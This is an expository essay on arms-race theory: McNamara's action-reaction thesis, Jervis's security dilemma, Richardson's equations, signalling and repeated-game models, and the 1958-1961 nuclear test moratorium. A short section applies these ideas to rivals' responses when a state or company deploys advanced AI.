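# Does One Side's Deployment of a Threatening Capability Provoke Its Rivals?

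## The question and the ideas it rests on

When one state puts a new weapon into service, its rivals often answer with weapons of their own. The best-known statement of this idea comes from Robert McNamara, then the United States Secretary of Defense, who told news editors and publishers in San Francisco on 18 September 1967 that build-ups of nuclear forces on either side "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". He called this the action-reaction phenomenon and said it fuels the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In his account, it occurs whatever either side intends and whether the weapons are offensive or defensive. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst who reproduces the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), considers it the best definition of the idea.

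In the same speech, McNamara argued against a heavy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, meant to defend the whole country against Soviet missiles, because the Soviet Union would then enlarge its offensive forces until they cancelled the advantage. But he also confirmed that the United States would build a system directed at China, according to an archive summary of the U.S. Department of Defense's press release of *18 September 1967*. His policy therefore rested on the claim that some deployments provoke a rival more than others do, which is weaker than his word "necessarily" implies.

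Which deployments of a threatening capability provoke rivals, and under what conditions? The question now also applies to advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most cognitive work. A government or company could deploy such a system without consulting the rivals it would affect.

### What a rival can do

A deployment is unilateral when one side puts a capability into service without the agreement of the rivals it affects. Rivals can be companies as well as states, though most of the theory concerns states. A rival can respond in more ways than the one McNamara had in mind, which was building more missiles to overwhelm a defence.

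| Response | What the rival does | Example, where the deployment is a missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Acquires the same capability | Builds its own missile defence |
| Offsetting | Acquires a different capability that defeats the first or cancels its effect | Builds more missiles than the defence can stop |
| Preventive attack | Uses force or sabotage now to stop the other side from becoming stronger later | Destroys the radars before the system works |
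| Retaliation in another field | Imposes a cost somewhere else | Restricts trade |
| Leaving an agreement | Withdraws from limits it had accepted | Quits a treaty on offensive missiles |
| Restraint | Holds back from something it would otherwise have done | Shelves a planned system of its own |
| No response | Carries on as before | Changes nothing |

A rival that shows restraint has changed course because of the deployment, though from outside this can look the same as no response. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out, for example, that McNamara himself gave the growth of Soviet missile forces as his reason for *not* building a thick defence of the United States. Wohlstetter (1974) wrote that the supposed iron law of reaction is made of plastic, because whether a state answers a build-up depends on whether the effort seems worth the sacrifice of other goals.

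A rival does not always respond in the way that makes the most military sense. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) quotes a 1965 analysis by Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute. Foster found that some new military spending by one superpower drew no reaction from the other. In other cases, the rival reacted in a way he considered irrelevant, copying the new weapon when one would expect it to develop a counter.

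### What it means to provoke

A deployment provokes a rival only if the rival would have acted differently without it. The difference may be in timing or scale. If a missile programme was coming anyway but arrives three years early because of the deployment, the deployment provoked only the speed-up. A countermeasure is anything a rival does that it would not have done without the deployment.

The order of events is therefore poor evidence. A build-up that follows a deployment may have other causes, and a real reaction may come before the deployment. McNamara rightly included "realistically potential actions" among the triggers, since military planners prepare for what an opponent might do. In the 1967 speech, which also circulates in abridged form as *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967), he said security meant assuming the "worst plausible case". Five years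 earlier, according to Arms Control Wonk, he had advised President Kennedy to buy double the estimated requirement for strategic forces. A rival that plans this way may react before the deployment and then do nothing visible when it comes.

McNamara's wording makes the claim hard to refute, because if a response can precede its cause, or answer a threat that never materialises, almost any build-up counts as a reaction to something. Wohlstetter called the action-reaction idea a "portentous tautology", and he had a point about McNamara's version. Testing the claim requires comparing what the rival built with what it would have built without the threatening deployment, and three other explanations could also account for a build-up.

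One alternative explanation for a rival's buildup is that the rival had already planned it. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told a congressional committee in 1979 that Soviet spending had shown no response to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Another is that domestic interests drove it. A 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, quoted by Trachtenberg and colleagues, attributed the *quantity* of Soviet arms mainly to a huge defence industry that needed stable production. The third is that both sides seized the same technical opportunity, in which case the side that finishes first appears to have provoked the side that finishes second. McNamara himself came close to this explanation when he spoke of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, in which pressure to buy a weapon that works well comes from many directions, regardless of prudent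 need. The opponent hardly figures in that account, which makes it hard to reconcile with his claim about reactions.

This evidence counts against some parts of McNamara's argument more than others. Trachtenberg and colleagues oppose the action-reaction thesis, and many of the former officials they interviewed served in the administrations whose weapons programmes are in dispute. Even so, Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that the two superpowers influenced each other. They reject the idea of a race that the United States led and could have stopped by holding back. Brown's remark is evidence against that idea, but it is weaker evidence against provocation, because a state that builds in either case may still build more, or sooner, when its rival does. The 1995 study also described the Soviet Union as responding to *qualitative* advances in American technology, even while its factories determined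 how many weapons it built. An official history of the strategic competition, which Ernest May and three co-authors completed in 1981, likewise rejected the view that either side armed only in direct reaction to the other, and found "complex patterns of mutual influence" instead. Identifying those patterns requires dated plans and budgets, and sometimes formal models of how each side's arms respond to the other's.

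### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz gave the standard explanation in 1950 for why a state would react to a deployment that its rival means only for protection. He called it the security dilemma. Groups with no common authority over them must worry about attack, so they acquire power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst too.

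*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) turned the idea into a theory of when the problem is severe or mild. Jervis observed that people within a country can protect themselves without alarming others, for example by putting bars on their windows. States have fewer ways to do this. A navy that can keep an island's shipping lanes open can also raid other coasts and cut other countries' trade. Its owner's peaceful intentions do not remove the danger, because intentions and governments change.

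Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is the balance between offence and defence. Offence has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. This depends partly on cost. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attacking forces, a state that feels threatened can restore its security with a smaller addition to its forces than the one that alarmed it. Its rival can then respond with a smaller addition still, and the exchange settles down. If offence is cheaper, the additions do not shrink in this way. An offensive advantage also rewards whoever strikes first in a crisis.

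Jervis's second condition is whether others can tell offensive weapons and postures from defensive ones. If they can, a state that is content with the existing order can show this by how it arms, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts to buy offensive weapons. A related term, distinguishability, is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Jervis also observes that a new railway near a border causes more alarm if it has no commercial value, since only a military purpose can then explain it.

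Combining the two conditions gives four situations. Jervis calls the world "doubly dangerous" when offence has the advantage and can't be told apart from defence, because even satisfied states must buy the weapons an aggressor would buy, and attack becomes the best protection. The world is "doubly stable" when defence has the advantage and can be told apart from offence. When defence has the advantage but looks much like offence, states alarm each other somewhat but can still live together. Jervis thought that most of history came closest to this third situation. When offence has the advantage but is recognisable, the security dilemma may disappear, but the danger of aggression remains.

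Two states have a strong reason not to attack each other if each can destroy the other after absorbing a nuclear first strike. Defending one side's cities would weaken that reason, so Jervis classes city defences as offensive weapons. This explains how McNamara could expect a purely protective system to set off a build-up.

The classification is the weakest part of the theory. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, remarked that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis concedes that many cases cannot be classified, but insists that some can, such as fortresses, which cannot advance into enemy territory. Scholars known as offensive realists, who hold that states seek as much power as they can get, doubt that the offence-defence balance has much effect on how states behave. They note that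 leaders in the same period disagree about whether attack or defence has the advantage. But a mistaken belief about the balance can matter as much as the actual balance for predicting how a state will react. European leaders before 1914 thought that attack would win quickly, and they armed and mobilised accordingly, although trenches and machine guns in fact favoured defenders.

### Firmness that provokes, weakness that invites

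In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis set out two opposed accounts of how threats and concessions work. According to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, in both accounts a government adopts a policy wrongly expecting it to make the other side comply, and the result is war, but the accounts differ over which policy is the mistake.

In the spiral model, a frightened rival takes a new deployment as a threat and arms or hardens its position. The first state sees hostility and does the same, so its firmness was a mistake. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds itself in this way, and complains that Jervis never properly spelled out its elements. In the deterrence model, weakness is the mistake, because an ambitious rival takes a failure to deploy as permission to push further.

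Each model has a typical error of judgement. The first is to treat every objection as an admission of guilt, which prevents a government from discovering that it has frightened someone. Jervis illustrates this with the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that founded NATO, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any country that felt threatened by the treaty should remember the proverb about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. The second is to mistake ambition for fear. British leaders in the 1930s, anxious not to repeat the spiral they believed had caused the First World War, took Hitler for an aggrieved man with limited demands.

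The American debate of the 1970s divided along these lines. Paul Warnke, later President Carter's chief arms negotiator, warned that unnecessary weapons would bring only a comparable Soviet response. Wohlstetter denied that there was a race. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* recounts his view that the Soviet Union was building up quickly while the United States slowly cut back.

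A rival's build-up after a deployment fits both models, so it cannot show which one applies. A frightened state would arm, and so would an ambitious one that had meant to arm all along. The difference is that without the deployment, the frightened state would have built less, while the ambitious one would have built as much or more.

### Why verifiability and stakes matter most for AI

Jervis's two conditions assume that a rival can inspect a weapon and judge what it is for. That assumption is doubtful for advanced AI, because the capability is software that can run in the same kind of data centre as commercial services, and one system might serve both a bank and an intelligence agency. Two other conditions in Jervis's article apply better to AI. Verifiability is how far a rival can establish whether a capability exists, what it is, and whether the other side keeps to limits on it. Stakes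 are how much the rival would lose if it did not respond to the deployment.

The two work together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, arming while the other side holds back is worth 3, an arms race is worth 2, and being caught unarmed is worth 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the state is more than two-thirds sure that the other side will hold back too. If being caught unarmed is worth −10 and the other values stay the same, the state must be more than 92 per cent sure. The worse it is to be caught unarmed, the more confident a state must be in its rival's restraint, and verification is one of the few ways to provide that confidence.

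Low stakes also give a state more time to decide how to respond. Jervis argues that a state that can survive being cheated need not act on the first ambiguous sign of a threat and can wait to see what the other side does. Inspection gives a state more time too, because it warns of trouble early. Dividing one large bargain into many small ones has a similar effect, because each step shows whether the other side is cooperating and no single betrayal does much harm.

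For advanced AI these safeguards could fail together. Some writers on AI expect it to give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. A rival that believed this would fear losing its independence, which Jervis treats as the worst outcome, in a single step that no one could divide into smaller ones. A rival that expected AI to be one more profitable industry would see less danger in waiting. A rival's response would therefore depend on what its leaders believed about the stakes, whether or not they were right. Good verification would only partly reassure them, because it can show what the other side has today but cannot bind what that side will do later if it grows stronger, a difficulty known as the commitment problem.

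All of this is inferred from Jervis's theory, which he built around armies, territory and missiles. The theory implies that a rival is most likely to match a deployment or attack preventively when the stakes look high and it can verify little about the capability, and least likely to respond when the stakes look low and it can verify what has been deployed.

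## How reactions between rivals are modelled and measured

Jervis's theory predicts when a rival is likely to respond to a deployment, but not how large the response will be or whether it will die down. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, had already proposed equations for working this out between the world wars. They link how fast one side's defence spending grows to how much the other side spends. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, considered them a mathematical version of the belief, held by many statesmen of the period, that arms races feed themselves.

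### Richardson's equations

Let x be the armaments of one state and y those of its rival, measured in spending or in weapons. Richardson's model is:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which a state's armaments grow. The term ky is the first state's reaction to its rival's armaments, and a larger k means a stronger reaction. The term −ax is the slowing effect of the cost of the first state's own armaments, which grows as it acquires more of them. The constant g covers whatever makes the state arm regardless of what the rival has, such as ambition, an old grievance or an arms industry seeking orders. It can be negative if there is goodwill between the two states. The letters l, b and h are the corresponding coefficients for the rival. If l is zero, the first state's armaments do not provoke the rival.

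Armaments stop changing when both rates are zero, which happens at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). Whether the two states settle at these levels depends on the size of their reactions to each other. Suppose the first state decides to keep one more unit. The rival eventually adds l/b units in response, and the first state then adds k/a times that amount, or kl/ab. Each further round multiplies the addition by kl/ab again, so if kl is smaller than ab, the additions shrink and their total is finite.

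The formal derivation gives the same condition. If u and v are the distances of the two states from the balance point, then du/dt = kv − au and dv/dt = lu − bv. The solutions grow or shrink as e^(λt), where λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Its two real roots add up to −(a + b) and multiply to ab − kl. Both roots are negative and any disturbance fades when ab > kl, but if ab < kl, one root is positive and the disturbance grows without limit.

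If a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 10, with time in years, both sides settle at 20. If the first state then adopts a lasting programme that raises g by 6, it adds 6 units, the rival adds 3, the first state adds another 1.5, and so on, until they settle at 28 and 24. The rival's 4 extra units are its countermeasure. The first state ends up with 8 extra units, 2 more than its programme alone would have added.

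If the first state instead makes a one-off purchase of 6 units and g stays at 10, its armaments jump from 20 to 26. The rival's armaments rise to just over 21 after about a year, and then both sides gradually return to 20. In this model, a deployment provokes a lasting response only if it reflects a lasting change of policy.

With k = l = 1.1, ab is 1 and kl is 1.21, so each round is larger than the one before. Two states that start at 20 reach about 226 after ten years and keep arming. With the same k and l but g and h both at −1, two states with 9.5 units each will gradually disarm, but if one of them adds 2 units, both will race upwards instead. The tipping point is a combined total of 20. A small deployment could therefore have a very large effect, though only between rivals who react this strongly.

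States have limited money, which the runaway case leaves out. Wohlstetter cites a 1958 study in which the National Planning Association, an American research group, supposed that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and that the West might then need half a million missiles to destroy those. At the going price, half a million missiles would have cost more than the American national product. Governments have other uses for money and would stop long before that point. In Richardson's terms, a and b rise as armaments do, so a race that starts out unstable may still level off.

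The basic equations also leave out delays. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a time lag, because decisions to buy arms never take effect at once. If the only lag is in how each side reacts to the other, the condition ab > kl does not change. But the countermeasure comes later, which makes it harder to connect with its cause.

Richardson's equations also let a rival respond only by changing how many arms it has. The rival cannot offset a weapon cheaply with a different one, attack, or leave a treaty. It reacts to the arms the other side has, regardless of what it believes the other side intends.

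### A model of trust

A second kind of model centres on beliefs about intentions. Two states each decide whether to arm or refrain, without knowing what the other will choose. The table uses invented numbers to show how much one state values each outcome.

| | Rival refrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State refrains | 3 | 0 |
| State arms | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will refrain. Refraining is worth 3p on average, and arming is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Refraining is therefore at least as good as arming when 3p is at least 1 + p, or when p is at least one half.

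Suppose that p is 0.6. Refraining is worth 1.8 and arming 1.6, so the state refrains. Then the rival deploys something alarming and p falls to 0.4. Refraining is now worth 1.2 and arming 1.4, so the state arms. The deployment changes the state's choice without changing the value of any outcome. If p had fallen from 0.9 to 0.7, the state would still have refrained, and if it had fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, the state would already have been arming. Richardson's model predicts a response in proportion to the deployment, whereas here the response depends on how close p already was to the level at which the state switches to arming.

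A deployment lowers a state's trust in its rival only if an untrustworthy rival is more likely to make it. Suppose a rival either refrains from arming when it can or always arms, and the state believes there is a 0.6 chance that its rival is the first type. For a deployment to lower that chance to 0.4, the second type must be 2.25 times as likely as the first to make it. If both types are equally likely to make it, the deployment is not evidence of the rival's type. This reasoning underlies Jervis's point about offensive and defensive weapons.

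The political scientist Andrew Kydd included this kind of uncertainty in a 1997 model of arms races. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) describes his model as having "greedy" states that want war and "security seekers" that want peace, with early armaments signalling which type a state is. Restraint can also be a signal. In the example above, if the estimated probability that a state is a security seeker has fallen to 0.4, a concession that a security seeker is one and a half times as likely to make as a greedy state would raise it back to 0.5. A concession that gives up nothing would not change the estimate, since a greedy state would be just as likely to make it.

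In Kydd's model, states that seek only security have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström found that this result depends on the model having only a few types of state.

### How a few committed armers unravel restraint

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a state that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses d. Arming has a cost c, which can be financial or political and is known only to the state's own leaders. A state that arms alone gains μ. If c is smaller than μ, the state arms regardless of what it expects its rival to do. All other states most prefer that neither side arms. Their worst outcome is to be the only one unarmed, because d is larger than any c.

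A state that thinks its rival will arm with probability q does best to arm if its own cost of arming is no more than (1 − q)μ + qd, where μ is the gain from arming when the rival does not and d is the loss from staying unarmed when the rival arms. Suppose, for illustration, that d is 10, μ is 0.4 and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8. Then 5 per cent of possible states are committed armers, with costs so low that they would arm even if sure their rival would not. Everyone knows this, so every state faces at least a 5 per cent risk that its rival will arm. At that risk, any state with a cost below 0.88 will also arm, which raises the share to 11 per cent. At an 11 per cent risk, states with costs up to 1.46 will arm, which raises it to 18 per cent. The share then climbs through 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 per cent, and the next step includes every state. All these steps take place in the leaders'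 reasoning about one another, before anyone has built a weapon. Every state, even a committed armer, would have been better off if neither side had armed.

Baliga and Sjöström call the exact condition for this collapse the multiplier condition. It requires F(c) × d to be at least c at every level of cost c, where F(c) is the share of states whose cost is c or less. There must always be enough states just above the current cut-off to keep the process going. If the other 95 per cent had costs between 1 and 8, the process would stop at once, because 0.88 is less than 1. Both restraint and an arms race would then be possible.

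The stakes matter here as much as the number of aggressors. If d doubles to 20 while that gap in the costs stays the same, being caught unarmed is twice as bad. The cut-off at a 5 per cent risk is then 1.38, which is above the gap, so the collapse is complete. A deployment can therefore start a race by making rivals fear being left behind, even if it reveals nothing about its owner's character.

Talk can prevent the collapse, even though promises in the model are not binding. Suppose that each side first announces whether it is a hawk or a dove. States with high arming costs honestly call themselves doves. Committed armers and others with very low costs also claim to be doves, in order to catch their rivals unarmed. States with costs in between call themselves hawks, because their main concern is to match the other side. If both sides say they are hawks, neither builds. If one says hawk and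 the other dove, both build. If both say dove, usually neither builds, though genuine doves accept a small risk that the other side is lying and will build. When committed armers are rare enough, talk reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to nearly zero. Baliga and Sjöström's example of a false dove is Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit his fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's.

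However, talk does not help if striking first brings a large advantage, because a state may then want to attack even a rival it expects to hold back. Baliga and Sjöström also explicitly assume that mutual distrust causes the problem, so their model cannot show whether the spiral model or the deterrence model fits a given case. It does show that the collapse requires uncertainty on both sides, because the chain of reasoning never starts if everyone knows what one of the two states wants.

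Both the trust game and its extension cover a single decision, and rivals who meet repeatedly can also punish or reward each other.

### Testing for reactions in military spending

The obvious way to test Richardson's model is to collect yearly military spending for two rivals and estimate k and l. Researchers usually test whether one side's past spending helps predict its rival's current spending, after accounting for the rival's own past spending. In 1981, the political scientists Stephen Majeski and David Jones applied causality tests to arms races, and others have since done so for India and Pakistan.

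India and Pakistan are a natural case to study because each has long treated the other as a military threat. Baliga and Sjöström cite the two countries as an example of escalation from mutual distrust, but their evidence consists of a Pakistani foreign minister's statement and a think-tank bulletin, both from 1999. Spending figures could in principle provide a firmer test, but for several reasons they often cannot.

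The main difficulty in measuring reactions is that steady spending is consistent with almost any reaction. If a state's spending equals k times its rival's spending plus a constant, g, and both states spend 20 a year, the state may be reacting strongly (k = 0.5, g = 10) or not at all (k = 0, g = 20). Only a change in the rival's spending can separate the two cases, and the change must have a cause that does not also affect the first state. A regional crisis does not qualify because it raises both g and the rival's constant, h, so two states that never react to each other would arm in step.

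Even if one side's spending predicts its rival's, it may not be the cause, because a rival can react in advance to spending it expects. India also prepares against China, so a rise in Indian spending may have little to do with Pakistan. When the test finds no link, the rival may still have responded in a way too cheap to show clearly in its total budget. The method works best for the response that Richardson modelled, regular additions of the same kinds of arms, and works poorly for a single deployment of a new kind of weapon.

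### Wohlstetter's test of American forecasts

Wohlstetter tested an earlier step in the action-reaction process, American planners' forecasts of Soviet forces. The version of the theory he attacked held that planners invariably overestimated those forces and armed against a threat that never came.

He collected every long-term forecast of Soviet missile and bomber numbers in the Defense Secretary's annual reports to Congress from 1962 to 1972, including recently declassified figures, and was able to check 51 of them. He used these reports rather than intelligence estimates because the Secretary relied on the reports to justify weapons programmes and had said that the top of his range was higher than the highest intelligence estimate.

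| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Forecasts whose midpoint was too high | Average midpoint as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

Even the top of the forecast range was too low in 42 of the 51 cases. The errors look worse if one leaves out missiles that the Soviet Union already had or had visibly begun to install, because the actual increase in intercontinental missiles then averages three times the midpoint of the forecast. The forecasters did not seem to learn from their errors. In January 1968 they reported that Soviet launchers had grown from 340 to 720 in a year, but they still expected the build-up to slow down.

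This is strong evidence against the claim that American planners invariably overestimated the threat, but the 51 forecasts are not all independent. Many concern the same Soviet build-up, so one mistaken belief about Soviet aims could have made dozens of them wrong. Wohlstetter thought that many Americans had assumed the Soviet Union would want only enough missiles to destroy a few cities. The period he studied also begins just after the "missile gap", the years around 1960 when Washington expected far more Soviet intercontinental missiles than appeared. He replied that the United States had underestimated the Soviet Union's shorter-range missiles by roughly as much.

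The New York Review of Books published the opposite view, that government experts had usually overestimated the Soviet threat. Its main example was a false alarm about vast Soviet missile defences. Wohlstetter counted only bombers and offensive missiles, so both views could be right. Washington may have expected too few Soviet missiles while expecting too many Soviet interceptors. Overestimating the interceptors could provoke a build-up even while underestimating the missiles was holding one back.

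A wrong forecast is only one possible cause of a reaction. Wohlstetter pointed out that underestimates can also lead to spending. The huge American air defences of the 1950s seemed worth buying partly because the studies behind them assumed the defences would not face intercontinental missiles until the late 1960s. An accurate forecast might have made them look futile.

His other evidence concerned what the United States did. In *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), he calculated that American spending on strategic forces, measured in 1974 dollars, fell from over $19 billion in its peak years before 1962 to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of the stockpile had peaked at two and a half times its 1972 level. The number of offensive warheads rose by about half after 1958–1960, but their average explosive power fell by more than three-quarters. Spending still fell by about $12 billion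 between 1962 and 1974 when a share of military overheads was included, using one formula from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation.

These figures rule out a runaway race in which both sides' strategic budgets kept climbing, but the two sides may still have been reacting to each other. In the stable version of Richardson's model, both sides settle at an arms level of 20. If the first state then loses interest in arming (g falls from 10 to 2) while its rival becomes more ambitious (h rises from 10 to 16), the first state's arms level falls to about 13 and the rival's rises to about 23. The levels move in opposite directions even though each state reacts to the other as strongly as before. Without the rival's build-up, the first state's level would have fallen further.

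According to the Arms Control Association, Paul Warnke did not dispute Wohlstetter's figures in his reply, which compared the superpowers to "apes on a treadmill". He cited the American response to Soviet missile defences in the 1960s, when the United States built defences and put several warheads on each missile. A falling budget can conceal a reaction like the addition of warheads. Warnke also proposed that the United States suspend many of its programmes and go further only if Moscow froze its own build-up. This would have been closer to an experiment than anything in the spending data, because the United States would have deliberately changed its behaviour and then observed the Soviet response.

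In *Understanding the Arms Race*, the strategist Colin Gray (1982) took a position between the two. He agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but thought it reasonable to believe in one, broadly speaking. Each superpower saw the other as its main adversary and was "almost desperately attentive" to its weapons programmes. Close attention makes a reaction possible but doesn't show that one occurred, since a state can watch carefully and then decide to do nothing.

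### Diplomatic reactions and public opinion

A rival may also respond without buying anything, by becoming less content with the existing order. Quackenbush and Drury (2011), in *National Missile Defense and (dis) Satisfaction*, looked for this response to American national missile defence programmes. Earlier work in their field had concluded that such a defence generally makes deterrence more stable, because a protected country can threaten retaliation more credibly. The danger was that it would also make other states discontented, and so more willing to challenge the existing order. Quackenbush and Drury measured this discontent using events data, which are coded records of how states act towards one another, for 1985 to 2004, and votes at the United Nations for 1985 to 2008.

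This approach covers many states over two decades and can detect diplomatic reactions that involve no spending. But the United States did much else in those years, including fighting two wars against Iraq, and researchers would have to account for the effects of those actions before attributing any rise in hostility to the missile defence. A lack of hostility would not prove much either, because a government can vote as it always has at the United Nations while its engineers design a missile to get past the defence.

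Survey experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of the questions. For *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel experiments in China and the United States. They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. They also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the situation from the other side's point of view. This changed the policies that respondents preferred, but often towards escalation.

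The trust game suggests that one possible reason is that someone who realises how threatening their own country looks has grounds to expect the rival to arm, which lowers p and makes arming the better choice. In a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, Abbe (2026) also warns that taking the other side's perspective carries risks.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested other possible remedies through surveys in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or the fact that each side frightens the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. This result fits poorly with Jervis's expectation that the dilemma eases when states can tell defence from offence, but it does not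 refute him, because a reminder in a questionnaire is much weaker than an inspector's report that a rival has only defensive weapons.

Random assignment shows what caused a respondent's answer, but not what a government would do. Ordinary citizens don't decide whether to deploy missiles, but Kertzer has found some reason to think that their answers are still informative. In a 2022 analysis of 162 pairs of experimental results, each comparing political elites with the public, he concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap between the two. Leaders also decide in groups, however, and Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues reported in *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025) that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed it less when new information arrived. If governments judge a rival's trustworthiness in the same way, a single deployment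 will change their beliefs less than it does in the trust game, and their existing opinion of the rival will matter more.

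## How one side's breach ends mutual restraint

Rivals who face each other repeatedly can hold back because of how the other side would respond later. Models of a single decision leave this out. A limit on weapons can then hold without outside enforcement, as long as each side expects that by breaching it, it would lose more later than it would gain now.

### When restraint enforces itself

In each round of a simple game, two states each choose whether to keep to a limit or breach it. If both keep to it, each scores 3 points, and if both breach it, each scores 1. If only one breaches, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a single round, a state scores more by breaching whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these scores in the computer tournaments he described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

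Now suppose that the game continues, and let w be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. A patient state that expects the rivalry to go on has a w close to 1. If its rival would answer any breach by breaching for ever, keeping to the limit is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). Breaching is worth 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Restraint is at least as good when

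w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A state that breaches gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round, so it holds back if it cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one. Slow detection weakens restraint because the punishment comes later and counts for less. If the gain from breaching is very large, a state holds back only if it cares almost as much about the next round as about this one.

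The result also depends on neither side knowing when the game will end. In a known last round, both sides breach because there is no future restraint to lose. Restraint in the round before can't change that, so both breach then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A state that is sure its rival will breach next year has the same motive to breach first. It gets 5 this year by breaching and 3 by waiting, and it gets 1 next year either way.

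Tit for tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments, is less harsh than permanent retaliation. It starts with restraint and then copies the rival's previous move. A forgiving version leaves some breaches unpunished, for example one in four, chosen at random.

| Strategy | Weight on the next round needed to deter a breach | Effect of one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | 0.5 | Both sides breach from then on |
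| Tit for tat | 0.67 | The two sides take turns to breach |
| Tit for tat that forgives one breach in four | 0.89 | About three acts of retaliation on average, then restraint |

The milder strategies need more patient rivals to sustain restraint, because a state can breach once, accept one round of punishment and return to restraint. Their advantage appears when signals are unreliable. Suppose two states both play tit for tat and a sensor wrongly tells the first that the second has cheated. The first retaliates in the next round. The second sees an unprovoked breach and retaliates in the round after, and they continue to alternate. Each state receives 5 in one round and 0 in the next, averaging 2.5 instead of the 3 from mutual restraint, and each believes the other started it. A second error may end the cycle or turn it into mutual breach, and if small errors keep occurring, the long-run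 average falls to 2.25.

Forgiveness ends such cycles, but a rival can exploit a state that forgives too often. With these payoffs, even a very patient rival starts to cheat if the other side overlooks more than a third of breaches. If a state always ignores an isolated breach, its rival can cheat every second round and get an average payoff of 4 per round.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

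The nuclear powers' first long pause in testing had no treaty and no inspectors, which makes it a good case for checking these ideas. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the opening of talks on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all fitted in more tests before that date.

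The first breach came within days. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) announced on 7 November that the Soviet Union was still testing. He considered the United States no longer bound by its offer. Strict tit for tat would have required an American test that month, but he continued the suspension in the hope that Moscow would stop. It did, and neither country tested for the next 34 months, according to the online Nuclear Weapon Archive.

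As the year's suspension ran out, Eisenhower's administration planned to move quietly towards testing in 1960 unless the Russians made concessions, according to Time's *The Atom*. On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) declared the United States "free to resume" but promised to announce any resumption in advance. The Soviet government had pledged in August not to test unless the Western powers did, as The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959) reported, and Khrushchev repeated the pledge five days after Eisenhower's declaration. The restraint therefore outlasted the formal commitment. A known end date would have unravelled it, but neither side had said when it would test, and each could still lose something by going first.

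France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and had held four tests by the end of April 1961. On 15 May 1961, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Talks*, the Soviet delegate in Geneva warned that his country would resume testing if France or any other Western power tested again. No Western power had done so by 30 August, when the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming. Its first explosion followed on 1 September. An American delegate in Geneva pointed out that the Soviet Union's own condition had not been met.

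The Soviet Union therefore acted first in 1961, so its decision needs another explanation. Khrushchev gave his reasons to Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, on 7 September, in a conversation recorded in the Soviet *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961). He complained that the world had tolerated the French tests and that American inspection was espionage. He also argued that the Soviet Union had held fewer tests than the Western powers and deserved parity, and he linked the decision to the dispute over Germany. He was defending an unpopular decision to a neutral leader, so some of these arguments may have played no part in it.

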